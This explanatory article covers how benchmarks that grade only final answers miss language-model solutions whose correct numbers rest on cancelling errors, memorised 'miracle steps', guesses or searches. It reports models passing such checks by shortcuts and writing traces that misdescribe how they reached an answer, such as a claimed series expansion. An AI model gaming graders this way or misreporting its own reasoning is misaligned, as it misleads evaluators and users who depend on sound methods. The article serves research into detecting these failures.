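# How to detect correct numerical answers that language models reach by unsound reasoning

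## How numerical answers are graded, and how a wrong argument can pass

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to write replies to prompts. It usually answers a physics or chemistry problem by writing out some working and then stating a number. The number can be right even when the working is wrong, because a false step may not change the answer, or the working may describe a calculation that never took place. Most scientific tests of language models check only the number, so they don't detect these errors.

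Such a test is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems, each with a reference answer that the test's creators consider correct. The working that a model writes on the way to its own answer is called its trace, or chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. A trace looks like reasoning whether or not it meets this definition.

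### From the model's text to a score

Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, gives a clear account of how a program can grade a number. The benchmark consists of calculations that hospital physicists make, such as the output of a radiotherapy beam. The prompt asks the model to put its result, with the unit, in a marked box. The grading program takes the last such box in the response and converts the value to the unit of the reference answer. It then compares the two. If x is the model's converted value, r the reference answer and b the permitted relative error, the response passes when

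|x − r| ≤ b|r|.

The value of b runs from 0.5% for calibrating a beam to 2% for radioactive decay. A response that gives a range or several alternatives fails.

Other benchmarks vary these steps but keep their order. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) have the model write a short program, which they then run. They accept the output if it is within 5% of the reference answer. Experts set a separate tolerance for each numerical problem in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark of research-level physics problems.

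Fixed rules work less well when the answer is a formula or a phrase, since the same answer can be written in many ways. Benchmarks therefore often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's solution. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of textbook and olympiad physics, applies rules first and sends whatever they reject to a judge model. In 6,720 verdicts on one model's answers, the rules accepted 739, and the judge model accepted a further 1,753 as equivalent to the reference answer, for instance where the model had rearranged a formula.

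Judge models often do not check the reasoning, even though they can read it. The judge in StudyBench receives the complete solution and the official derivation, but its instructions include the sentence "You are not grading the derivation" and require it to accept a matching answer "even if the reasoning was imperfect". *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects, likewise has its judge model extract the final answer and decide only whether it matches, allowing a small margin for numbers.

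All of this is answer-only grading: scoring a solution solely by whether its final answer matches the reference answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, write the rule in symbols. For a solution s, with extracted answer â(s) and reference answer a*,

score = 1 if â(s) ≡ a*, and 0 otherwise.

The trace enters this formula only as the text from which the grader takes the answer.

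The method's appeal is mostly practical. Phan and colleagues attribute the popularity of multiple-choice and short-answer tests to their "objectivity and ease of automated scoring at scale". Writing the problems can take a great deal of expert labour, but grading each additional model then takes very little. A rule-based program such as Nusrat's also returns the same verdict every time it grades the same response, which a tired examiner may not do.

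Answer-only grading also gives full credit for any method that produces the right number. Graders don't have to list the permitted methods in advance, and a model can use an unusual but valid one, but an invalid argument that reaches the same number passes too. Humanity's Last Exam encouraged question-writers to alter a question when they saw a model answer it correctly by faulty reasoning, for example by changing the number of answer choices. This makes a lucky guess less likely, but it doesn't address arguments whose errors cancel.

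### A block on a slope

Suppose a block starts from rest 5 m above the bottom of a frictionless slope inclined at 30 degrees to the horizontal. How fast is it moving when it reaches the bottom?

Gravity would accelerate a falling block at g = 9.8 m/s², but the slope lets this block move only along its surface. The acceleration in that direction is a = g sin θ, where θ is the angle of the slope, so a = 9.8 × 0.5 = 4.9 m/s². The distance along the slope is L = h / sin θ, where h is the starting height, so L = 5 / 0.5 = 10 m. For constant acceleration from rest, v² = 2aL, and therefore

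v² = 2 × (g sin θ) × (h / sin θ) = 2gh = 98 m²/s², so v = 9.9 m/s.

Now take a solver who overlooks the slope and writes that the block is in free fall through 5 m. This solver uses g for the acceleration and h for the distance:

v² = 2gh = 98 m²/s², so v = 9.9 m/s.

The answer is correct, although the block is not in free fall and both numbers used in the formula are wrong. The acceleration is twice what it should be (9.8 instead of 4.9 m/s²) and the distance is half (5 instead of 10 m). The speed depends only on the product of the two, so the errors cancel.

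The free-fall argument gives the right speed for every angle, not just 30 degrees, and for every starting height, because the factor sin θ cancels. Without friction, conservation of energy means that all the potential energy the block loses, mgh for a block of mass m, becomes kinetic energy, ½mv², so its speed at the bottom is the same as if it had fallen straight down. An examiner who suspected the solver and repeated the question with new numbers would therefore get another correct answer.

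Asking for the time of descent does expose the mistake. From L = ½at² it follows that t² = 2L/a. The time depends on the distance *divided* by the acceleration, and here the two errors reinforce each other. Half the distance over twice the acceleration makes t² four times too small, and t two times too small:

- free fall: t = √(2 × 5 / 9.8) = 1.0 s
- actual slide: t = √(2 × 10 / 4.9) = 2.0 s

The true time is √(2h/g) / sin θ, which depends on the angle. The free-fall argument also wrongly has the block moving straight down at the end. This error doesn't affect the answer, which is a speed and so has no direction.

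### Grading the argument

An answer-only grader gives both solvers full marks because each answered 9.9, which matches the reference answer. The free-fall solution is an unjustified correct answer, meaning that its written reasoning does not establish its correct final answer. Some papers call this a false positive, because the grader's positive verdict is false when applied to the whole solution.

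The alternative is process grading, which scores the written reasoning, step by step or as a whole, in addition to or instead of the final answer. A person or judge model grading the free-fall solution step by step should mark "free fall" as an error, because the slope pushes on the block all the way down.

Graders who want to give partial credit can use a rubric, a list of criteria with points. A simple rubric for this problem might give two points for a valid principle (conservation of energy, or the component of gravity along the slope), one for applying it properly and one for the answer, 9.9 m/s. The free-fall solver would get one point out of four. A solver who chose the right principle and applied it properly but miscalculated the square root, writing 8.9 m/s, would get three. Answer-only grading would give the free-fall solver full marks and the other solver none.

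Some benchmarks use both kinds of grading. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of olympiad-style problems by the short final answer and a set of research tasks by ten-point rubrics, which a judge model applies and on which seven points count as a success. GPT-5.2, the best model overall of those tested, scored 77% on the olympiad set and 25% on the research set. The two sets contain very different problems, so the gap is weak evidence of the grading method's effect. Wang, Lin and colleagues use rubrics because, they say, problems with easily checked answers are usually narrow.

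Process grading is harder when a solution omits its reasoning, as the block example also shows. Suppose a model writes only "v = √(2gh) = 9.9 m/s". The energy argument and the free-fall argument both include this line, so a grader can't tell which one the model used. Evaluators treat such cases differently. The rubric instructions in *PhysScope* (2026) don't allow a bare final answer to earn marks for steps that the solution does not show. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) looked for the first false step in each solution, and did not count a plausible claim as false merely because its justification was incomplete. Under that rule, the single line contains no error, even though it leaves the answer unjustified.

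### Where the distinction comes from

Language-model researchers first contrasted checking answers with checking reasoning mainly as a question about training. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a natural-language task. They compared outcome-based feedback, which depends only on whether the model's final answer is right, with process-based feedback, which supervises the steps. Blog posts had already discussed this distinction.

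On grade-school word problems, a model trained on final answers and one trained to imitate worked solutions gave wrong answers at nearly the same rate, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with correct answers, human annotators found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. These figures are rough, since the 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both annotators must agree on the error and 31.7% if one is enough. In one faulty solution, the model had to work out how many face masks a person uses every two days at six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

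In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder mathematics and far more human feedback. They trained reward models, which score solutions, and used them to pick the best of many attempts at each problem. One kind learned from final answers and the other from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. On a set of recent school and competition exams, the step-trained model's picks had the correct final answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the answer-trained model's. The researchers still graded the picks by their final answers, so the result shows that supervising steps leads to more correct answers, but it does not directly show how many of the chosen solutions were sound.

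Both approaches remain in use. Reward models that score steps have become central to methods that spend extra computation at answer time, according to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But these reward models are learned and can be biased. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that when a program can check the answer, the reward in training typically depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Many models are therefore trained under the same rule that is later used to grade them on benchmarks.

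### Three questions about a correct answer

It helps to keep three questions apart. Is the answer correct? Does the written argument establish it? And did that argument produce it? The block allows every combination of the last two:

| What the solver does | Is the answer correct? | Does the written argument establish it? | Did that argument produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works from conservation of energy and writes that down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
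| Works from free fall and writes that down | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remembers 9.9 m/s from a textbook, then writes the energy argument | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remembers 9.9 m/s from a textbook, then writes the free-fall argument | Yes | No | No |

Answer-only grading gives all four solvers the same mark. Process grading can distinguish the energy argument from the free-fall argument. Neither method can distinguish between a solver who used conservation of energy and one who remembered the number and added the energy argument afterwards, because both may write the same text.

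Correctness is the easiest of the three to judge, but a grader checks only whether the answer matches the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose reference answer was wrong or made no physical sense.

It is harder to judge whether the argument is sound than whether the final answer is correct. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists examine model solutions to these questions and, separately, had two language models debate the same solutions. The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of cases, and on whether the solution contained an error in 79.3%. When both identified a faulty step, they chose the same one only about half the time.

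The text of an argument may not show whether it produced the model's answer. An explanation is faithful if it reports the considerations or computations that actually produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that a written trace need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens inside the network. Ran and colleagues describe a case from an earlier atmospheric science benchmark, in which GPT-4o was asked for the order of accuracy of a numerical scheme. It wrote that it had carried out a series expansion and collected the error terms, but they believe it reached its answer by a rule of thumb. This is one reason they have the model write a program, which they run themselves to get the number they grade. They can then inspect the calculation behind the number, but not the model's reasons for writing that particular program.

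## Errors in the working that leave the answer correct

The free-fall solution to the block problem is an unsound derivation, meaning that at least one of its written steps is false or does not follow from the steps before it. An unsound derivation can still justify its answer, as when a solver proves the result and then adds a false remark about something else. A grader who finds an error in a solution with the right answer therefore has to work out why the answer is correct despite the error, and whether the argument depends on the false step.

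### Six kinds of error

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied how flawed mathematical reasoning can still lead to correct answers. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that depended only on its final answers, then collected 680 of its solutions, four for each of 170 competition questions. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each solution, reported any errors and how a flawed argument could still have led to the right answer, and drafted a list of error types from its reports. Four PhD students with training in advanced mathematics then judged every solution themselves and assigned each flawed one to a type on the list or to "other", with an explanation. The researchers revised the list accordingly. They discarded five questions, one because it needed a missing diagram and four because the students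 could not judge the solutions with confidence.

The final list has six kinds of error, covering 131 cases. In a separate table, Mang and colleagues count 152 flawed solutions among 403 correct answers from the same model, and they do not explain why the two totals differ.

The most common kind, with 34 cases, is a neglected precondition, in which the model performs an operation without checking that it is valid. For instance, dividing both sides of an equation by x is valid only if x is not zero. A model that divides x² = 2x by x gets x = 2 and loses the other solution, x = 0. If the question asks for the positive solution, the answer is still right.

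In another 18 cases the model makes an unverified assumption, such as treating a triangle as equilateral because that makes its area easy to calculate. If the question asks for the largest possible area and the equilateral triangle has it, the model gets full marks without having shown why. In 21 cases the model overgeneralises from a few examples. It might test n = 1, 2 and 3, find that n² + n is even each time, and conclude that it is always even. Three examples don't prove this, although it is true because n² + n = n(n + 1) and one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

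These three kinds make up 73 of the 131 cases. They mostly involve a claim that is true, at least for the question at hand, but not justified. The other three kinds usually involve something plainly wrong.

In 15 cases the error does not affect the answer. For example, the model finds x = −5 when the correct value is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x. These cases also include early rounding that does not change the final digit, and pairs of errors that cancel.

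Numerical coincidence accounts for 22 cases. The standard example is 16/64. Cancelling the two sixes gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same trick also turns 13/34, which is about 0.38, into 1/4. Mang and colleagues also mention a probability question for which the model gets 9/20 when the true probability is 7/22. The required answer is only the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 for both fractions.

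One of their cases shows how hard it can be to notice that an answer is correct only by coincidence. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. Undoing one application means undoing all three operations, but the model counted each operation it undid as a whole application, so it went back two applications instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still correct because one application turns (x, y) into (−x, 2 − y) and a second turns that back into (x, y). The point therefore returns to its starting position after any even number of applications, including both two and six.

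In the remaining 21 cases, the working is wrong or makes no sense, and then the correct expression appears without explanation. These jumps are the "Miracle Steps" of the title. In one example, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and writes the correct value, x = 73, on the next line.

A single solution can contain several of these errors. One problem was to find all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a certain equation. The model tried two pairs and rejected both, then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checked the equation only for n = 1 and treated the pair as a solution. While trying to show that there were no others, it calculated f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, which did not affect the answer.

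### Do the unexplained jumps come from memory?

An unexplained jump suggests that the model already had the answer. If so, the solution is a shortcut solution, which replaces the step being tested with guessing, searching or recall. Mang and colleagues tested this idea by making the model output a final answer with no working. They used a search procedure to list its 64 leading candidates and checked whether the correct answer was among them.

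The list contained the correct answer for 33% to 73% of questions, depending on the question set. It contained the correct answer for 83% of questions with unexplained jumps and 63% of questions with other kinds of flawed solution. Mang and colleagues think memorisation during training probably contributes to the jumps: the model has memorised the answer but cannot reconstruct the derivation, so when its own derivation fails, it jumps to the memorised answer.

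They also doubt that easy questions explain the result, because on competition sets such as AIME, an American school contest, the model gets fewer than 20% right at the first attempt even with working. Guessing seems unlikely too, since an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. These arguments are weaker for the 90 of the 170 questions that came from two other, generally easier sets. A list of 64 candidates is also a lenient test. For one question whose answer was 809, the list included 807, 808, 809 and 810, which could come from a rough estimate as well as from memory.

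The comparison between 83% and 63% is also weak evidence. The labelled sample contains only 21 unexplained jumps, so a gap of 20 percentage points would amount to about four jumps. Mang and colleagues describe the link with memorisation as a correlation. Showing that memorisation causes the jumps would require changing what the model has memorised, for example by training one copy with the answers and another without them.

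Some evidence suggests that jumps become more common when a problem is too hard for the model. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that, on AIME questions, general-purpose models reached correct answers by flawed reasoning more often than specialised mathematical models did. This was mainly because one of the general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, produced more reasoning jumps and logical errors.

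### Load-bearing steps

Mang and colleagues gave the reflection question to a second version of their model, which they had trained with rewards for its reasoning. This version derived the formula (−x, 2 − y), showed that two applications cancel out, and concluded that six leave the point where it began. It then checked its answer by applying the process one step at a time, but wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3).

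Both versions answered (−7, −1), and both solutions count as flawed under the six-part scheme, but only the first version's answer depends on its mistake. A step is load-bearing if the argument for the final answer fails without it. To test whether a false step is load-bearing, a grader can delete it and everything later that uses it, then see whether the rest still establishes the answer. This removes the whole argument from the first solution, but only part of an unnecessary check from the second.

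Yeadon and colleagues made a similar distinction in physics. They had three leading models each write a solution to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 237 solutions in all. The final answer was correct in 154 of them, and 24 of these 154 contained a false step. They sorted the 24 errors by their role in the solution:

- Eight were in an exploratory branch, or the model repaired them before its conclusion. In a problem on quantum channels, a model claimed that a certain quantity, the Choi rank, was one. Several steps later it calculated the rank as d, and it went on to the correct result.
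- Seven were supplementary claims. One question asked for the amplitude of a wave after it had passed through a slab of material. The model misdescribed the form of the transmitted wave, which affects its phase but not its amplitude.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic errors that did not change the requested result. In one, the model included the same wrong factor, equal to 1 or −1, in two places, and the two multiplied to give 1.
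- Two were load-bearing.

One of the two load-bearing errors concerned a mathematical model of a violin. The task was to identify which parameters change when the player fits a mute to the bridge, and whether the last of them, a resonance frequency, goes up or down. The language model answered "down", which is correct because the mute adds mass and so lowers the frequency. But it justified this answer by saying that the *amplitude* decreases, which doesn't show that the frequency does.

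The other came from a theory with extra dimensions of space, in which a list of numbers called eigenvalues describes the possible vibrations. The task was to count the eigenvalues below 14. The model's working relied on the false claim that the nonzero eigenvalues come in exactly equal pairs, and it also used a wrong frequency. It counted zero and one pair, which makes three. The two eigenvalues in the supposed pair are different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so three is the right answer.

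This coding rests on only 24 solutions. For 16 of them, the physicists' and the models' reviews did not settle the label, and an author had to decide. In an earlier trial, annotators had disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues present the two lucky cases as illustrations and do not use them to estimate how common such cases are.

Another approach is to decide in advance which steps matter. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote a "minimal reasoning skeleton" for each of 150 mathematics problems, which lists the two to ten intermediate claims that a solver needs to derive the answer. A judge model compares each step of a solution with the skeleton, and a formula turns its verdicts into a score out of ten. Of 996 solutions with correct answers, 66 (6.6%) scored three or less, and Zheng and colleagues call these lucky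 guesses.

The label is too strong because the formula also deducts up to five points for an early error and up to three for a solution much longer or shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference has five steps and a model writes ten, of which only the first is wrong. The solution starts with nine points, loses five for the early error and three for its length, and ends with one, even if the other nine steps establish the answer.

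A skeleton can also work poorly for unusual methods, because the claims a solution needs depend on its route. A solver who uses forces on the block needs its acceleration, but one who uses conservation of energy does not. Zheng and colleagues found that their judge model agreed better with human scorers when it saw only the final answer than when it followed the skeleton. They suspect that people are more willing than the judge to accept valid routes that differ from the skeleton.

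Some researchers call a step "load-bearing" if the model's output causally depends on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step of a model's reasoning and checked whether the error reached the final answer. It did in 33.5% of cases when the altered step came a quarter of the way through the reasoning, and in 22.5% when it came three quarters of the way through. Here the term refers to a step that the written argument depends on, even if changing it would not change the model's answer.

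### Three hard cases

The two main studies define an error differently, and on two of the following cases they give opposite verdicts.

| Case | Is it an error for Yeadon and colleagues? | Is it an error for Mang and colleagues? | Does the written argument depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false remark that the model later withdraws | Yes | No | No |
| A true lemma that the model states without proof | No | Yes | Yes, if the argument uses the lemma |
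| Two errors that cancel | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a solver writes that the block is in free fall, notices the slope, and starts again with conservation of energy. Yeadon and colleagues record the first false statement even if the solver repairs it, because finding the earliest error is more reliable than judging which error was responsible for the result. Mang and colleagues tell their judge model to ignore errors that the solver corrects. Ignoring them is right when assessing whether the working justifies the answer, provided that the solver has abandoned the false claim. A solver might reject "free fall" in words and still use 9.8 m/s² for the acceleration later.

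*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step as wrong if it uses an earlier error as a premise to advance the argument, for instance by choosing an answer because of a dog's bark that is not in the recording. It does not mark a step as wrong merely for restating or organising earlier material that contains an error.

An omitted lemma is harder to detect. One of Mang and colleagues' problems concerns a triangle of numbers in which each row begins and ends with 1, and every other entry is one more than the sum of the two entries above it. The task is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet listed cases, found that a function they needed had the same value at 21 as at 1, and declared without proof that it was periodic.

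The last digit is in fact periodic, because the sum of row n is 2ⁿ − n. The last digit of 2ⁿ repeats every 4 rows and that of n every 10, so the last digit of the sum repeats every 20. Row 2023 therefore ends in the same digit as row 3, whose sum is 5. But one matching digit is not enough to establish the period. The sum of row 7 is 121, which ends in the same digit as the sum of row 1. A solver who stopped there would conclude that the pattern repeats every 6 rows and would answer 1 instead of 5.

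Yeadon and colleagues would accept the unproved claim, but *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether models can find the first error in a mathematical solution, counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. That seems the better test of whether the answer is justified, but graders must decide how much a solver may leave unsaid. A solver doesn't need to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, but the repeating pattern in the triangle problem is the main thing to prove.

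Errors that cancel are a problem because they often look harmless afterwards. In the free-fall solution, correcting the acceleration but not the distance gives v² = 2 × 4.9 × 5 = 49, so v = 7 m/s, which is wrong. The answer is right only because the solver made both errors, and the solver gives no reason why they should cancel. The same applies to the wrong factor of 1 or −1 that appeared twice. Yeadon and colleagues class that error as harmless because the result does not change. By the strike-out test it is load-bearing, because the model calculated its result from the two expressions that contain it, although replacing one wrong formula would repair the whole solution. If all seven of their numerical and algebraic errors were like this, the number of unjustified answers would be nine out of 154, not two.

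### Should harmless errors count?

Counting every slip can exaggerate how often models reach correct answers by luck. In the physics sample, 16% of correct answers came with a false step, but Yeadon and colleagues judged that the argument depended on the error in only about 1% of correct answers. Most of the arguments with a false step were otherwise sound.

Counting slips also penalises models that show more of their work, since a longer solution has more places to go wrong. After Mang and colleagues' model was trained with rewards for its reasoning, it wrote longer solutions and a smaller share of them were flawed, but the number of errors irrelevant to the answer rose from 67 to 118. A rule that counts only false statements is also too lenient on solutions that show little work, since it passes a bare formula like the one-line solution to the block problem.

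The usual reply is that an error which does no harm in one question can be fatal in the next. The examples above bear this out:

- If the reflection process had run five times instead of six, the model's method would have given (−7, 1). The correct starting point would have been (7, 3).
- A model that divides x² = 2x by x finds the positive solution, but it gives the wrong number of solutions.
- If the question about eigenvalues had used 11.82 as its limit instead of 14, the right count would have been two. A model that believes the non-zero eigenvalues come in equal pairs can only answer one or three.

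This matters because people mostly use models on problems that have no reference answer. A benchmark score is useful to them only if the methods that produced it also work on those problems.

The reply is more convincing for some errors than for others. Miscounting the applications of a process is a faulty method, and a model that uses it once may well use it again. Writing 1 instead of 3 in an optional check looks more like an accident. If a model withdraws its own false claim, that is some evidence that it would do so again. Yeadon and colleagues and Mang and colleagues did not test the models on altered versions of their questions, so their results don't show how often an error that was harmless in one version would produce a wrong answer in another.

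Graders can record both whether a solution contains an error and how serious the error is. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), a judge model labels an error major if it significantly affected the reasoning or the final answer, and minor if it did not materially change the result. The researchers applied these labels only to solutions with wrong answers. When the answer is right, a grader has to base the label on the reasoning alone. If the label depended on how the error affected the answer, even the free-fall argument would count as a minor error.

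## Answers reached by guessing, searching or remembering

A solution can have no false steps and still not justify its answer. Ren and colleagues give a chemistry example in which a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate, calculated that it is 81% thallium, and gave it as the answer. The calculation and the answer are right, but the model didn't try any other salt, so its solution doesn't rule out the carbonate (87% thallium) or the nitrate (77%).

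This matters because other compounds can pass the same check. A hydrogen phosphate ion has the same charge as a sulfate ion and almost the same mass, so thallium hydrogen phosphate is also 81% thallium. A model that happened to try the phosphate first would have found that it fits.

In another example, a model identified a different metal salt and justified its answer. It derived an equation linking two unknown masses from the data before trying iron. It then checked iron against every condition in the question and used the equation to rule out the other candidates. The model in the previous example also tested a candidate but did not rule out the others.

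Graders who look for false steps can fail to distinguish solutions that rely on a shortcut from those that do not. Ren and colleagues ran a step-by-step error checker on 226 solutions with correct answers. It found no error in 14.7% of the 109 that relied on a shortcut and reported an error in 53% of the 117 that did not.

### A definition of shortcut solutions

Ren and colleagues call a shortcut solution a "solution hack". They write C(q) for the ability that a question q targets, and M(q) for the set of methods that experts would accept as ways of using that ability. M(q) can contain many methods besides the one in the official solution. A solution is a hack if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces C(q) with a shortcut outside M(q). To apply the definition, a grader considers three questions:

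- *Targeted crux:* does the shortcut replace a step that the question is intended to test? Guessing an incidental value along the way doesn't count.
- *Capability bypass:* does the method avoid the targeted ability, or does it use that ability in an unusual way?
- *Derivational support:* does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

They found five common kinds of shortcut:

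- Numerical search means homing in on a value by repeated calculation when the question calls for a derivation. One such method is bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer.
- Enumeration means trying candidates one after another, often stopping at the first that fits.
- Pattern guessing means extending a rule from a few cases. A model that needed a formula for a sequence listed 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, saw that the tenth term was 16, and guessed that the nth term is n times the golden ratio, rounded down.
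- Formula guessing means stating a formula from memory or because it looks plausible. One question asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope. The model got stuck on the forces, wrote "let's recall known fact", and gave the correct shape, a parabola, with two lines of justification.
- Answer guessing means proposing a whole answer and checking that it fits, as with the thallium salt.

A sixth category holds everything else, such as silently dropping a condition and solving an easier problem.

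Formula guessing made up 66% of the shortcuts in physics, and answer guessing 60% of those in chemistry. Numerical search, enumeration and pattern guessing together accounted for about a quarter of the shortcuts in mathematics and less than 7% in the other two subjects, probably because a mathematical answer is often easy to check. These shares are rough, because when an early version of the judge model and a human expert both found a shortcut, they put it in the same category only 48% of the time.

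### When trial and search are legitimate

The definition depends on the role that a technique plays. As *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out, the same enumeration can fall on either side of the boundary. Ren and colleagues draw it as follows:

| Shortcut | Legitimate use of a similar technique |
|---|---|
| Guessing an answer and checking it against conditions that other answers might also meet | Testing candidates where this is an accepted method and the check is conclusive |
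| Stating a formula as "known" at the step where the solver should derive it | Citing an established theorem that the question allows, and applying it correctly |
| Inferring a general rule from a few cases | Covering every relevant case, or proving the rule |
| Searching numerically for a value that the solver should derive | Using numerical calculation to verify a result already derived |
| Dropping a stated condition | Stating and justifying an approximation that the question permits |

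The paper's main example of a shortcut is less clear than the table. The problem is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number, N. The model took the sixth root of N, about 200,162, which must lie between the smallest and largest of the primes. It tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, then multiplied sets of six consecutive primes until it found one whose product was N.

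Ren and colleagues judge that this solution fails on all three counts, because the search replaces the central step, it avoids the number theory that the question targets, and the final check shows only that the candidate matches the product. The last criticism seems wrong, because every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes. Once the model has found six primes whose product is N, no other set is possible, so the check proves the answer.

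The primes solution may lack evidence of the targeted ability, but even that is hard to judge because Ren and colleagues do not say what derivation they expected. Their definition therefore covers both solutions that leave the answer unjustified, like the thallium one, and solutions that justify it by a method the question was not meant to test, like the primes one.

### Measuring how much of a score comes from shortcuts

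Ren and colleagues use three main measures. Accuracy (Acc) is the share of solutions with a correct answer. The hack ratio is the share of all solutions that use a shortcut, including those with wrong answers, although the definition itself covers only correct ones. Derivation-adjusted accuracy (DAA) is the share of solutions that have a correct answer and no shortcut. If h is the share of *correct* answers that came from shortcuts, then

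DAA = Acc × (1 − h).

For two of the models they tested, this gives:

- GPT-5.5: 48.1% × (1 − 0.210) = 38.0%
- Kimi-K3: 46.9% × (1 − 0.110) = 41.7%

GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers than Kimi-K3 overall, but fewer without a shortcut. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview's rank changes more, from fifth of eleven models on accuracy to second on DAA.

The accuracy of the adjusted scores depends on correctly judging which solutions used shortcuts. To provide a reference for these judgements, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs in mathematics, physics or chemistry label 300 solutions to hard problems, one expert per solution. The experts found shortcuts in 35.2% of the solutions, with rates of 45.9% in mathematics, 26.5% in physics and 33.0% in chemistry.

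The researchers deliberately included many solutions that an early version of their judge had flagged, so these percentages don't show how common shortcuts are. After correcting for this, they estimated rates of about 37% in mathematics, 22% in physics and 38% in chemistry for the three models in the sample. These rates include solutions with wrong answers as well as correct ones.

The final judge is a panel of three models that vote on each solution without access to the reference answer, and no model votes on its own solutions. On the labelled solutions, the panel missed more shortcuts than it falsely reported, so Ren and colleagues treat their results as lower bounds.

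### How common shortcuts are

The main test covered 3,528 solutions by the eleven models to competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Shortcuts produced 44.1% of the correct answers from GPT-4.1, which was deliberately included as a weak model, and 8.2% of those from Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, the lowest share. Yeadon and colleagues found a much lower rate, two load-bearing errors in 237 physics solutions, but they counted false statements, not missing derivations.

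Shortcuts were more common on harder problems. The hack ratio was 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Part of this rise occurred because only strong models attempted the easy problems. With only the strongest version from each model family, the ratio still rose, from 2.2% to 16.1% and then 26.3%.

The hack ratio depends on more than difficulty. PHYBench, a set of physics problems whose answers are formulas, is among the hardest sets in the study but had the lowest hack ratio, 16%. The mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam had the highest, 42%. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula, but they do not claim to have shown that this is the cause.

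Newer models usually took fewer shortcuts. The ratio fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4 on the same set of problems. It fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions of Claude Opus, but rose to 35.2% in the next version, Claude Opus 4.8.

### Telling the model not to take shortcuts

If a model could have derived the answers that it guessed, forbidding guesses should make it derive them. Ren and colleagues tested this with four instructions. Each also let the model state that it could not solve the problem rigorously, because a model without that option might hide its shortcuts. Three strong models attempted hard problems, producing 1,008 solutions under each instruction. The table shows the results for the mildest and strictest instructions. The mildest states the grading rule and allows a search if it is complete and no analytical method exists. The strictest makes the model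 name its method before starting and mark each key step as derived or guessed.

| Instruction | Correct answer | Correct, with no shortcut | Shortcut, right or wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| State the grading rule | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Name the method and mark each step | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

Under the strict instruction, the models mostly refused to answer where they had previously used a shortcut. They didn't derive more answers, which suggests that they could not have derived most of the answers they had guessed.

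The strict instruction also reduced the number of correct answers reached without shortcuts. This accounted for 3.4 points of the 8.2-point fall in accuracy, and the loss of correct answers reached by shortcuts accounted for the other 4.8. In physics, where shortcuts rarely gave correct answers even before the instruction, DAA fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. The mild instruction lowered overall accuracy by 1.7 points and left overall DAA almost unchanged.

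On easier problems, banning shortcuts sometimes produced more derivations. In competition mathematics, telling models to prove that the answer was the only possible one raised DAA from 51.9% to 56.2%.

One weakness of the experiment is that the instructions and the judge are based on the same expert labels. The instructions therefore indicate roughly what the judge checks for, so part of the fall in shortcuts could come from a change in how the models present their solutions.

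### Changing the question so that the shortcut fails

Test designers can alter the question to make a shortcut useless, instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction. Ran and colleagues tried several alterations in their study of AtmosCoder-Bench, a benchmark of 436 problems from 13 textbooks on atmospheric and environmental science.

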